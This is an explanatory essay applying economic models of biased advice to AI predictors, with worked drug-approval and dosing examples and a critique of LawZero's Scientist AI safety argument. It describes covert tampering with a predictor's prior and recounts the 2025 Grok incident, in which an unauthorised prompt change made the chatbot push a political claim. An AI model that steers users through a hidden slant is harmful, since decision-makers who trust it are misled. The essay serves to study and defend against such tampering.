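# Advice from a Possibly Biased Expert: Strategic Information Transmission and AI Predictors

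## Why might a predictor without goals still be a biased adviser?

People who have to act on something they don't know often ask someone who knows more, as a patient asks a surgeon or an investor asks a broker. The adviser usually wants something too. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a listener can learn from such an adviser, under the name of strategic information transmission. In their models, a *sender* reports to a *receiver*, who reads the report and acts. The sender knows the *state*, which is the fact that the receiver's best action depends on, such as whether an operation will help. If the sender would like a different action from the one that is best for the receiver, economists call the gap between the two actions the sender's *bias*.

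AI predictors are a newer kind of adviser that takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Some researchers hope to build predictors without goals. Such a predictor could still be a biased adviser, because the people who developed it may have wanted particular answers.

### Two correct calculations, two verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a committee must approve or refuse a drug. Approving a safe drug gains 1, approving a harmful one loses 9, and refusing gives 0. If *p* is the probability that the drug is safe, the expected value of approval is *p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9. This is negative when *p* is below 0.9, so the committee approves only if the drug is at least 90% likely to be safe. (At exactly 90%, the two choices have equal value, and we assume the committee approves.) The committee has trial results it cannot interpret, so it asks a predictor.

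The predictor works by Bayes' rule, the standard recipe for changing one's mind in the light of evidence. It starts from a *prior*, the probability it gives to "safe" before it takes the trial into account. It then asks how much more probable these results are if the drug is safe than if it is harmful, a number that statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. The outcome is the *posterior*, the probability with the evidence taken into account. The rule is simplest in odds:

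posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the results are four times as probable if the drug is harmful as if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio for safety is 1/4. A predictor with prior odds of 4 to 1 for safety (80%) updates to 1 to 1 and reports 50%, and the committee rejects the drug. A predictor with prior odds of 36 to 1 (about 97%) updates to 9 to 1 and reports 90%, and the committee approves it.

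Both predictors have applied the rule correctly. But suppose the lower prior is right, and four in five drugs of this type are safe. Then fifty of every hundred drugs with results like these are harmful, and a committee that approves them all gains 50 and loses 450. It would have done better to refuse every drug without taking advice. The prior also changes how much evidence a drug needs for approval. If the prior odds of safety are 4 to 1, the trial must favour safety by at least 9 to 4. If they are 36 to 1, the drug passes unless the trial favours *harm* by more than 4 to 1. Whoever set the higher prior greatly reduced the evidence needed for approval without having to speak to the committee.

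More data weakens the effect, but slowly. If a second and a third trial come out as badly as the first, the predictor that started at 4 to 1 drops to 20% and then 6%, while the other drops to 69% and then 36%. Their odds always differ by a factor of nine, but this matters less once both are low. A slanted prior therefore does the most harm on questions where evidence is thin, which are the ones a committee is most likely to want help with.

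More data may not help when the bias is in the *hypothesis space*, the set of explanations to which the predictor gives any probability. For example, a predictor might start with an 80% probability that a drug is safe, 15% that it injures the liver slowly, and 5% that it injures the liver fast. The trial then shows a few late liver injuries. This pattern has a 10% chance of appearing if the drug is safe, 50% if the harm is slow, and 10% if the harm is fast, since a fast poison would have struck early. The evidence favors harm over safety by 4 to 1, as before, and the predictor again reports 50%. If the predictor leaves out slow harm, "safe" starts at 80 parts in 85, or 94%, and stays there after the trial, because the two remaining explanations each give the late injuries only a 10% chance. Data from later patients can't bring slow harm back, because updating on evidence never raises a probability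 of zero.

A shift of this kind is a *slant*, whether it comes from the prior or the hypothesis space. The word implies no motive, since a designer who sincerely overrates new drugs produces the same 90% as one paid by the manufacturer.

### The case for a predictor with no hidden agenda

The most developed argument for a goalless adviser concerns the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the worry that current training methods can give AI systems goals that no designer specified. The systems first learn to imitate text that humans wrote with purposes, and then receive rewards for answers that people approve of, and either step can produce such goals.

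Bengio and colleagues' alternative is a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. First, the designers rewrite the data so that "someone claimed X" and "X" are different records, which lets the system explain a claim without assuming it is true. Second, they never select a predictor based on what happens when people use its answers, a property Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. They call a predictor with no stake in the results of its answers disinterested.

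An honest predictor, in the sense used here, is "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic." The prior, the model class (roughly, the hypothesis space) and the data determine its outputs, and no utility attached to the effects of an answer influences them. Bengio and colleagues add that such a predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has a bad prior.

In the drug example, the predictor that reports 90% is honest. Its prior, its hypotheses and the trial results determine its answer, and it gains nothing from approval. But it is hardly calibrated in the usual sense, because only half of the drugs it rates at 90% turn out safe, not about nine in ten. So "calibrated" in that definition has to mean something like "faithful to the posterior", which is only as good as the prior, hypotheses and data used to compute it.

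Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem, and one of the four ingredients of their safety argument is that the prior and the dataset must be neutral, purely epistemic inputs. They have in mind a broad prior, for instance one that favours explanations with short descriptions, and they require that nobody has selected the data adversarially. They think such selection would be difficult and very unlikely to happen by accident, but ruling it out is outside the scope of their analysis. They also acknowledge that their argument does not exclude the possibility that someone engineers the prior or the data collection so that the posterior itself steers users towards harm. In its own summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero similarly notes that the argument covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but does not by itself cover deliberate human misuse or one-off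 honest mistakes.

The guarantee cannot simply be extended to an engineered prior. The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training loss, and the factor by which training can raise that share. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny, because serious harm would take many wrong answers that all err in the same direction. In their illustration with a mental-health chatbot, 10,000 safety judgements would all have to go wrong. If each had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of doing so, the chance of all of them going wrong would be 10 to the power of −20,000.

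A slanted prior produces that coordination automatically. If it overestimates the safety of new drugs, it pushes every answer about new drugs in the same direction. None of those answers counts as an error, because the training loss measures distance from the posterior, which is slanted too. The theorem's test of danger also relies on the posterior. It defines a predictor as dangerous if deploying it raises the odds of harm, according to the posterior, by more than a set amount, so if the prior underrates the harm, the test does too.

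The formal version of consequence-invariance has this limit too. Roughly, it requires the predictor's answers to stay the same when possible futures that the prior treats as equivalent are swapped. Bengio and colleagues write that this gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". If the prior favors one outcome 36 to 1, the two outcomes are not equivalent, so the test does not apply to them.

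The mathematics does put one safeguard on the hypothesis space. The prior must give every causal model some positive probability, so nobody who follows the rules can exclude slow liver damage entirely. They can still give it a very low probability. If the prior odds against slow harm are a billion to one, and each bad trial counts 4 to 1 in its favour, it takes fifteen such trials to reach even odds.

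How neutral a prior can be is a harder question. In a talk the year before, published as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), Bengio defined the target posterior "assuming somebody gives us a fairly uninformed flat prior". A preference for short descriptions narrows the choice of prior, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, and somebody has to pick the language. One response is to calculate with a set of priors, as in robust Bayesian statistics. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), which presents its proposal as a complement to the Scientist AI, points to this approach. The committee would then hear "between 50% and 90%", which better reflects the lack of a single right prior and would lead a cautious committee to refuse. But whoever sets the limits of the set still has some of the power that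 came with choosing the prior.

*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical essay by LawZero's Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), argues that a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no goal, whereas one that "artificially places double the weight on one class does have a preference". Under the usual logarithmic loss, doubling the weight on a class doubles the odds that the classifier gives to it. Weighting "safe" nine times as heavily would therefore turn odds of 1 to 1 into 9 to 1, as the higher prior did. Judged by its outputs, then, the slanted drug predictor is the same as a classifier with a preference. But it makes no plans and does nothing to bring approvals about, and if anyone wants the drug on the market, it is the person who set the 9 to 1 odds.

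### Who is the sender, and when do they act?

That person is the sender in the economists' sense, or at least the party whose interests matter. The predictor is more like an instrument that they set and left running. The models describe what the receiver can do about this in terms of an *equilibrium*, which is a way of reporting and a way of reading reports such that neither the sender nor the receiver would gain by changing their own part alone. The equilibrium depends heavily on when the sender exercises their influence and whether the receiver can see it.

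In *cheap talk*, the speaker can shape each answer. For example, the manufacturer's representative might see the trial results and then tell the committee how safe the drug is. The claim carries no penalty in itself, nobody can check it, and it does not bind the representative, who can tailor it to the case and to what the committee is likely to believe. Some information may still get through in coarse form if the two sides' interests are not too far apart.

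In *persuasion*, as economists use the word, the sender publicly announces how it will test and report before it knows the results, and cannot change the method afterwards. If the builder published the predictor's prior of 36 to 1 and the committee thought 4 to 1 was right, the committee could divide the reported odds by nine, get a probability of 50% and refuse. An announced method can still serve the sender, who chooses what it will reveal, but the receiver knows how to interpret the result.

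A *hidden slant* is also introduced in advance, but secretly. The builder, or someone with access to the builder's work, sets the prior at 36 to 1 and either doesn't disclose it or claims it is 4 to 1. The committee sees 90% and can't tell which prior produced it.

Tampering with a prior fits this last description best. The prior is set before the first question arrives, so the person who set it cannot tailor each answer as the representative can. In the Scientist AI design, the predictor keeps no memory from one query to the next, and the effects of its answers never feed back into the same training run. The tampering is also easy to hide, because a trained neural network need not store its prior as a number that an outsider could look up, and users have to take on trust what the developer publishes about it.

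In one documented case, an insider secretly changed a deployed chatbot to push a view, though crudely. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept raising "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. One user had asked for a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). South Africa's government says there is no evidence of persecution, as The Star's *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (2025) notes. In a statement reprinted by 404 Media, xAI said that at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before each conversation. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated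 its policies and values. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its review process for prompts and promised further checks on employees. Accounts differ on whether xAI identified the person. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025) says an employee made the change, while Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* says the company did not reveal who it was.

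This account rests on xAI's word, and the change was to a prompt rather than a prior. Still, the case shows that one person inside a developer can alter what a widely used system tells its users, and that a written review procedure may not stop them. It is much weaker evidence about subtle slants. Users noticed this change within a day because the chatbot was answering questions about baseball with racial politics. If a predictor's odds that a drug is safe were raised ninefold, it would report 90% when the right answer was 50%, and nothing about the reply would look strange.

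After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompt, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) recounts. This disclosed an influence that had been hidden, but the improvement was limited. By July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler," and xAI had to remove another directive. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their prompts. Reading the instructions therefore does not tell a user how the answers will change. The economists' announced method is more informative than a published prompt because the receiver knows how the reports depend on the facts.

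A predictor's hidden slant does not change in response to the user's corrections, which helps the user. If the committee discovers the factor of nine and divides the predictor's odds by it, the predictor keeps producing the same numbers, and the correction stays right for every later drug. A human representative, by contrast, can start saying "99%" once the committee treats "90%" as 50%. With the predictor, the hard part is finding the factor, or judging how likely its possible values are.

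This protection lasts only until the builder releases a new version. A builder who expects the committee to divide by nine can set the next version's prior at 324 to 1. The same bad trial then gives odds of 81 to 1, which the committee divides by nine to get 9 to 1, and it approves. So the contest between sender and receiver can resume, with the sender adjusting at each release rather than in each sentence.

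## How much can an expert with a known bias tell you?

A representative who answers a discount with a bigger claim and a builder who raises the next version's prior are doing much the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out where this leads in a simple case, with one expert, one listener and a conflict of interest that both know about. They found that the expert still conveys some information, but only which range the truth lies in, and the ranges get coarser as the conflict grows.

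Suppose the committee has approved a drug and must now set the dose on a scale from 0 to 1. The state is the best dose for patients, and the committee initially considers every value on the scale equally likely. The manufacturer's representative knows the state from studying the trials, but wants the committee to set the dose higher by an amount *b* because higher doses bring in more money. The committee's loss is the square of the distance between the dose it sets and the best dose. The representative's loss is the square of the distance between the dose set and the representative's preferred dose, which is the best dose plus *b*. Both sides know all of this except the state, which only the representative knows. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

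### Why the committee cannot subtract the bias

Suppose *b* is 0.04 and the best dose is 0.50. If the committee believed every report, the representative would say 0.54. The committee knows about the bias, so it might subtract 0.04 from whatever it hears. But the representative can anticipate this and say 0.58. Whatever fixed amount the committee subtracts, the representative can add the same amount to 0.54, and the dose will still be 0.54.

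Using a cleverer rule to convert reports into doses doesn't solve the problem. If the rule can produce every dose on the scale, the representative sends whichever report produces 0.54. The committee then sets doses 0.04 too high for nearly every drug, notices, and drops the rule. So full revelation cannot be an equilibrium when the state can take any value, however small the bias is.

If the state can only take a few values, a biased sender can still be honest. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides on cheap talk (*Lecture 4*, 2024) use a scale with four values: 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. Suppose the bias is 3/16 and the state is 0. Telling the truth misses the sender's favourite action by 3/16, while claiming 1/4 misses it by only 1/16, so the sender lies. If the bias is below 1/8, the smallest available lie overshoots the favourite action by more than the truth falls short of it, so the sender does better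 to be honest. On a continuous scale there is always a smaller lie, but Crawford and Sobel showed that the two sides can recreate the gaps by using language too vague to express small lies.

### How the blocks form

Suppose the representative says only which of several intervals contains the best dose. The committee's best reply is the midpoint of that interval, since every dose inside it is equally likely to be the best. For this to be stable, the representative must never want to name the wrong interval, and checking the boundaries is enough to confirm this.

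Call a boundary *t*, the length of the interval below it *L*, and the length of the interval above it *U*. Naming the lower interval produces the dose *t* − *L*/2, and naming the upper one produces *t* + *U*/2. A representative whose state is exactly *t* must be indifferent between them. If they strictly preferred the upper dose, so would someone whose state was slightly below *t*, and that person would lie. The representative's favourite dose at the boundary is *t* + *b*, so indifference requires this to lie halfway between the two doses on offer:

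*t* + (*U* − *L*)/4 = *t* + *b*, and therefore *U* = *L* + 4*b*

Each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are *N* intervals and the lowest has length *L*₁, the lengths add up to *N*·*L*₁ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. The lowest interval needs a positive length, so *N* intervals are possible only if

2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1

With a bias of 0.04, at most four intervals fit, because 2 × 0.04 × 12 is 0.96, which is below 1, while 2 × 0.04 × 20 is 1.6. From lowest to highest, the intervals have lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49. The boundaries fall at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51, and the committee sets one of four doses: 0.005, 0.095, 0.345 or 0.755.

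To see why nobody lies, suppose a representative knows that the best dose is 0.10 but would like 0.14. They can't exaggerate slightly, because no message produces 0.14. They can get either 0.095, which is 0.045 too low for them, or 0.345, which is 0.205 too high, so they tell the truth. The report is believable here because it is vague. If the committee asked for a more precise figure, the representative could exaggerate slightly again.

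The blocks also differ in size. The representative wants to push the dose up, so a claim that the best dose is very low goes against their interest, and the committee can take it almost literally. But a biased representative would like to say the best dose is high whether or not it is, so the committee can conclude from that claim only that the best dose is in the top 49% of the scale.

The committee's expected squared error is the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12, or about 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 if the committee learned nothing and always chose 0.5. The typical miss, which is the square root of the expected squared error, falls from about 0.29 to about 0.11, still nearly three times the bias. If the bias is 0.12, only two intervals fit, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74, and the expected squared error is about 0.0352. When the bias *b* reaches 0.25, the condition for two intervals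 (4*b* < 1) fails, and the representative's words carry no information.

For small biases the error is roughly *b*/3, so cutting the bias tenfold cuts the error about tenfold. If the committee let the biased representative choose the dose, the error would be only *b*², or 0.0016 in the first case, though committees have other reasons for not handing over decisions.

The representative is also worse off when information is lost. Wolitzky shows that their expected loss is the committee's error plus *b*², which is about 0.0148 when the bias is 0.04. If they could prove the truth every time, it would be 0.0016. They would be better off if they could commit to honesty before seeing the trials, but once they know the state they have a reason to misreport it, and the committee knows this.

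Every equilibrium belongs to this family of patterns. Wolitzky proves this by taking any two doses that the committee sometimes sets. Representatives with higher states prefer higher doses, so some dividing state separates those who prefer the lower dose from those who prefer the higher one. At that state, the representative's favourite dose lies between the two. The committee's favourite dose for that state does too, because the committee sets the lower dose only after hearing from representatives below the dividing state and the higher dose only after hearing from those above it. The two favourites are *b* apart, so the two doses must be at least *b* apart, and only a limited number of such doses fit on the scale.

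### When the question is yes or no

The original drug committee could only approve or refuse, which changes what a biased expert can usefully tell it. If the representative gains from every approval, whatever the drug is like, they will always send whichever message gets it approved, so the committee learns nothing. Wolitzky lists this among the games in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

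A representative who would also lose if a harmful drug were approved, for example through lawsuits, can do better. The committee approves when the drug is at least 90% likely to be safe. Suppose the representative knows this probability, the committee considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely, and the representative wants approval from 85% upwards. Then "approve" means that the probability is between 85% and 100%, or 92.5% on average. The committee follows the advice and gains 0.25 per approved drug on average, although it approves some drugs it would have refused if it knew the probability.

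If the representative's bar is 70%, "approve" means 85% on average, and the committee would expect to lose 0.5 on each approval. It therefore refuses every time, whatever the representative says. With these numbers, a fairly modest conflict of interest is enough to make the advice worthless, because this happens once the representative's bar falls below 80%, only ten points under the committee's.

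### Why nothing might get through anyway

The numbers so far apply only if the two sides settle on the most detailed partition they can, but the two sides could also end up communicating nothing. If the committee ignores the representative and always sets the dose at 0.5, the representative loses nothing by talking at random, and the committee is right to ignore random talk. This outcome, called *babbling*, is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, even one in which the two sides want exactly the same thing.

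There are intermediate cases too. If the bias is 0.04, the game has one equilibrium for each number of intervals from one to four:

| Intervals | Lengths | Committee's expected squared error | Dose after the lowest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 | 0.087 |
| 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.005 |

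Most of the gain comes from the second interval, and the fourth adds very little. Before the representative learns the state, both sides prefer more intervals. Sobel (2007) adds in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* that, for a fixed number of intervals, both sides do worse as the bias grows.

Sensible players may not choose the partition with four intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, found the argument for that choice weak, because the representative speaks after learning the state, and by then their preferences may have changed. For example, a representative who knows that the best dose is 0.46 would like 0.50, which is the dose they get from babbling, while the partition with four intervals gives them 0.345.

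The usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria don't help either. They restrict how the receiver can interpret a message that nobody expected the sender to use. But when messages don't directly affect payoffs, the sender can use every message in any equilibrium, so none has to be unexpected. Farrell proposed an alternative in 1993 that fixes how the receiver must read certain unused messages. Chen and colleagues note that it is too strict, because in the uniform-quadratic case it rejects every equilibrium whenever there is more than one.

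Their own condition, *no incentive to separate*, holds when a sender with the lowest possible state would not prefer to prove that state, even if they could. In the dose example, this sender is a representative who wants a dose of 0.04 when the best dose is 0. Proving the state would get them a dose of 0, which misses by 0.04. Under babbling they get 0.5 and miss by 0.46, so they would rather prove it. The same is true with two intervals, where they miss by 0.17, and with three, where they miss by 0.047. With four intervals they get 0.005 and miss by 0.035, so they have no reason to prove it. Only the most detailed partition satisfies the condition, and Chen and colleagues prove that this holds generally under a regularity condition that the uniform-quadratic case meets.

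Intuitively, an admission against one's own interest should be believable. A representative who wants high doses has little reason to pretend that the best dose is zero. Chen and colleagues also support the condition by making the game slightly more realistic. In one version, some senders always tell the truth and some receivers always believe what they are told. In another, lying leaves the sender slightly worse off. As these changes shrink towards zero, the remaining equilibria satisfy the condition, provided that higher states always go with higher claims and higher claims with higher actions.

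Wolitzky points out that it is unclear how far either that proviso or the added honesty would work alone. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, keep the proviso and replace the added honesty with learning. When players must use strategies that rise with the state or the message, repeatedly removing inferior strategies leaves a single equilibrium, and players who keep adjusting to each other's last move converge to it. This is decent support for using the most detailed partition as a forecast. It is less reassuring about a particular committee that has already decided to stop listening, since a committee that ignores every message cannot discover that one has become informative.

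Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that partition equilibria exist, gives a counterexample to them, and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds. Wolitzky places the error in the step from an equilibrium with *N* intervals to one with *N* − 1. In the uniform-quadratic case, that step follows directly from the inequality above, because if *N* intervals fit on the scale, so do *N* − 1. The numbers here therefore don't depend on the faulty argument.

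### What changes when lying costs something

In cheap talk, words have no fixed meaning. The representative could call the top interval "low" and the bottom one "high", and the committee would make the same decisions as long as it knew the code. The theory therefore cannot explain why biased experts exaggerate. Stock analysts, for instance, tend to be too optimistic about companies that their firms do business with.

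*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains exaggeration by assuming that the sender is worse off when the literal content of a message is false. An audit might catch the false report, faking the numbers might take work, or the sender might dislike lying. Suppose this adds *k* times the square of the gap between the report and the truth to the sender's loss. Suppose also that the state has no upper or lower limit, so the sender can always make a bigger claim.

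There is now an equilibrium in which the sender overstates every state by the same amount and the receiver subtracts it. Call the overstatement *c*. If the sender raises the report by a tiny amount, the receiver's action rises by the same tiny amount, which is worth 2*b* per unit to the sender. The cost of lying rises by 2*kc* per unit. The sender stops when the two are equal, so

*c* = *b*/*k*

If *b* is 0.04 and *k* is 0.5, the sender adds 0.08 to the true state in every report. The receiver subtracts 0.08 and acts on the truth. The sender gains nothing from the exaggeration and incurs a penalty of *b*²/*k*, or 0.0032. The sender can't switch to honest reports, because the receiver would still subtract 0.08 and act as if the state were lower than it is. A smaller *k* increases the sender's penalty, because the larger overstatement outweighs the lower penalty rate. When the scale has a floor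 at zero and the sender with the lowest state reports it honestly, the overstatement grows from zero towards *b*/*k* as the state rises.

In this setting, unlike in cheap talk, the receiver can subtract the bias, because the cost of lying limits how far the sender will distort the report and so makes a stable correction possible. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception. Whether a statement is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of the words, and whether it deceives depends on how the audience reads it. For example, a sender who believes 0.50 and reports 0.58 has lied, but hasn't deceived a receiver who knows to correct the report to 0.50.

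But some audiences do take reports literally. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who can lie without penalty to many readers, cares about their average response, and knows that a share of them believe whatever they read. The sender then overstates by the bias divided by that share. With a bias of 0.04 and one credulous reader in ten, every report is 0.4 too high. The careful readers subtract 0.4 and are right, while the credulous ones overshoot by 0.4, so the average response is 0.04 too high, as the sender wanted. The fewer credulous readers there are, the larger each one's error. Kartik and colleagues think this may justify rules that force banks to separate their research from their other business, since a bank would have no reason to do so voluntarily and the rule would protect readers who can't decode its reports.

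Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, returns to a state between 0 and 1 and shows that full revelation is impossible at any cost of lying, as long as telling the truth minimizes that cost for the sender with the highest state. Full revelation would require each sender to claim more than senders with lower states, but the claims would reach 1 before the state did, leaving no higher claim for the remaining senders. In the equilibria he studies, senders with low states reveal them through inflated claims, and those with high states all make the maximum claim.

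In the dose example, with a bias of 0.12 and a cost weight of 0.5, Kartik's equations give a cutoff at about 0.71. If the best dose is below the cutoff, the committee can work it out exactly from the inflated claim, but above the cutoff every representative claims the maximum and the committee sets about 0.86. The committee's expected squared error is roughly 0.002, compared with 0.0352 when talk was free. Free talk conveys no information once the bias reaches 0.25, but with a cost weight of *k* some information gets through until the bias reaches *k* + 0.25.

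The cost of lying thus connects two older theories. As it approaches zero, senders all make the top claim or pool in a few blocks, as in cheap talk, and their language is wildly inflated. Reports approach the truth as the cost becomes very large. Kartik also considers a sender who always wants to look as high as possible and can stay silent without penalty. If the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest state, nobody gains by keeping quiet, and the same pattern of inflated claims remains.

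### Which assumptions a tampered predictor breaks

The results on cheap talk assume that the sender and receiver share a prior, that the question has one dimension, that the sender cannot commit to a way of reporting, and that the receiver knows the sender's bias. A predictor with a slanted prior fits none of these assumptions well, and some of the departures help the user.

The committee and the representative share a prior, meaning they agreed about what was likely before the trial results came in. The representative knows the truth, so the committee only doubts whether the representative is reporting it honestly. A slanted predictor, by contrast, can be wrong even when it reports its actual estimate.

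Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to move the other towards their own view. Suppose a new trial comes out well 80% of the time for a safe drug and 20% of the time for a harmful one. A committee that is 80% confident the drug is safe will move to 94% if the trial comes out well and to 50% if it comes out badly. A builder who sincerely believes the odds of safety are 36 to 1 expects the committee to end up at about 85% on average, and so has a reason to favour open evidence. The committee expects the same trial to lower the builder's confidence on average.

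In the dose example, the conflict was over a single quantity. Wolitzky describes a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh for experts who know about several things. A seller has two goods, and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains equally from either sale, so "you should buy something" is worthless advice, but the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better. Telling the buyer which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 in this example, and both sides gain. Wolitzky questions how robust such equilibria are, because the seller is exactly indifferent between the messages, and a slight preference could determine which good the seller recommends.

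A committee can sometimes learn from a biased predictor by comparing its answers to different questions. If the bias multiplies the odds of safety by nine for every new drug, the probabilities are all too high but stay in the same order, so the committee could still rely on the predictor to identify the safer of two new drugs. It couldn't do so if the bias favoured one manufacturer's drugs.

The representative in the dose example chooses what to say after learning the state, so a listener can't recover the truth by subtracting the known bias. A predictor's builder can respond to users' corrections only by slanting a new release further. Odds have no upper limit, so this situation looks more like costly talk on an unbounded scale than like a dose with a maximum. If a larger slant is worse for the builder, for instance because auditors are more likely to notice it, the slant could settle at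 a fixed amount that users learn to subtract. If a larger slant has no downside for the builder, nothing in these models would stop it from growing.

The hardest assumption to replace is that the receiver knows the bias. In the partition with four intervals, the committee is often wrong, but not in any particular direction, since the doses it sets and the best doses both average 0.5. It can avoid being misled because it knows what the representative wants and how strongly. A committee reading a predictor that someone may have tampered with knows neither. If it assumes there is no slant and there is one, its errors all favor whoever set the prior. If it corrects for a slant that isn't there, it refuses drugs it should have approved.

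## How should a report be discounted when its slant is uncertain?

The committee therefore needs a rule for how far to shift its estimate when it reads a report that may be slanted. The rule is exact if the committee knows the slant, and gets rougher the less the committee knows about it.

### Dividing out a known slant

A committee that knows the predictor's prior can divide it out of the reported odds and put its own in its place:

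corrected odds = reported odds × (committee's prior odds ÷ predictor's prior odds)

In the drug example, this means dividing the odds by nine, which turns a report of 90% back into 50%. The committee loses no information, and would lose none even if the factor were 9,000, as long as the predictor gave enough decimal places. The report would then be 99.989%, and rounding it to 100% would make it uninformative. Two committees that disagree about new drugs could use the same report, since each would apply its own prior.

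Dividing the reported odds by a fixed factor doesn't work when the slant is in the choice of hypotheses. The predictor that left out slow liver damage reported 94%, or 16 to 1, after a trial with late injuries, when the right odds were 1 to 1. If the trial had shown no late injuries, the predictor would still have reported 16 to 1, but the right odds would have been 6 to 1. The committee would have to divide by 16 in the first case and by about 2.7 in the second, and it can't tell from the report which case applies. To correct the answer, it would have to reanalyze the trial data with the missing hypothesis included.

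### When the size of the slant is uncertain

Suppose the committee knows that the builder probably raised the odds of safety, but not by how much. The calculation is easier in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, because a slant that multiplies the odds adds a fixed amount to their logarithm. Even odds have log-odds of 0, odds of 9 to 1 have log-odds of about 2.2, and odds of 1 to 9 have log-odds of about −2.2. The reported log-odds *r* are the honest log-odds *h*, which an unslanted predictor would have given, plus the amount added by the slant.

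Suppose that *h* varies from drug to drug along a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0 with variance *H*, and that the committee's beliefs about the slant follow another bell curve, with mean *m* and variance *S*. If the honest value is *h*, the slant must be *r* − *h*. The most probable *h* is the one that makes both numbers as unsurprising as possible, so it minimises

*h*²/*H* + (*r* − *h* − *m*)²/*S*

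Setting the derivative to zero gives *h*/*H* = (*r* − *m* − *h*)/*S*, and therefore

*h* = (*r* − *m*) × *H*/(*H* + *S*)

The committee subtracts the slant it expects from the report, then multiplies the result by the variance of honest reports divided by the total variance. This shrinks the result towards even odds. If honest reports centre on some other value, the committee shrinks it towards that value instead.

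For example, the committee might consult the predictor only about doubtful drugs, for which about two-thirds of honest reports would fall between 10% and 90%. The committee thinks the builder roughly tripled the reported odds of safety, with a two-thirds chance that the factor is between one and nine. In log-odds, the honest reports have a standard deviation of 2.2, and the slant has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.1. The weight *H*/(*H* + *S*) is then 0.8.

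The predictor reports odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. Dividing the odds by three gives 12 to 1, or 92%, which would be enough for approval. But multiplying the log-odds by 0.8 then lowers the odds to about 7.3 to 1, or 88%. This second adjustment is needed because a very high report is a sign that the slant may be larger than expected.

Even 88% is slightly too high. It is the probability at the committee's best estimate of the honest log-odds, but the true value could be higher or lower. A higher value can raise the probability by at most 12 percentage points, while a lower one can reduce it much further. Averaging the probability over the whole range of possible values gives about 84%.

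The weight depends on *S* but not on *m*. A predictor known to multiply the odds by a hundred is therefore as useful as an honest one. A predictor with no slant on average can be nearly useless if its slant might be large in either direction. If the slant is as variable as the honest reports, the weight is one half, so the committee takes the square root of the reported odds, turning 16 to 1 into 4 to 1.

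Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, find the same pattern among people who report honestly but start from different priors. Each person has a prior mean, which Sethi and Yildiz call a perspective, and nobody else can see it. Each person then gets a noisy signal about the state and reports an average of the two. An observer can rescale that opinion to estimate the state, but the estimate has a noise variance of

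1/*π* + 1/(*π*²*v*)

Here *π* is the precision (one divided by the variance) of the source's information, and *v* is the precision of the observer's beliefs about the source's perspective. The first term comes from the source's uncertainty about the state, and the second from the observer's uncertainty about the source's perspective. Neither term depends on how far the source's perspective is from the observer's.

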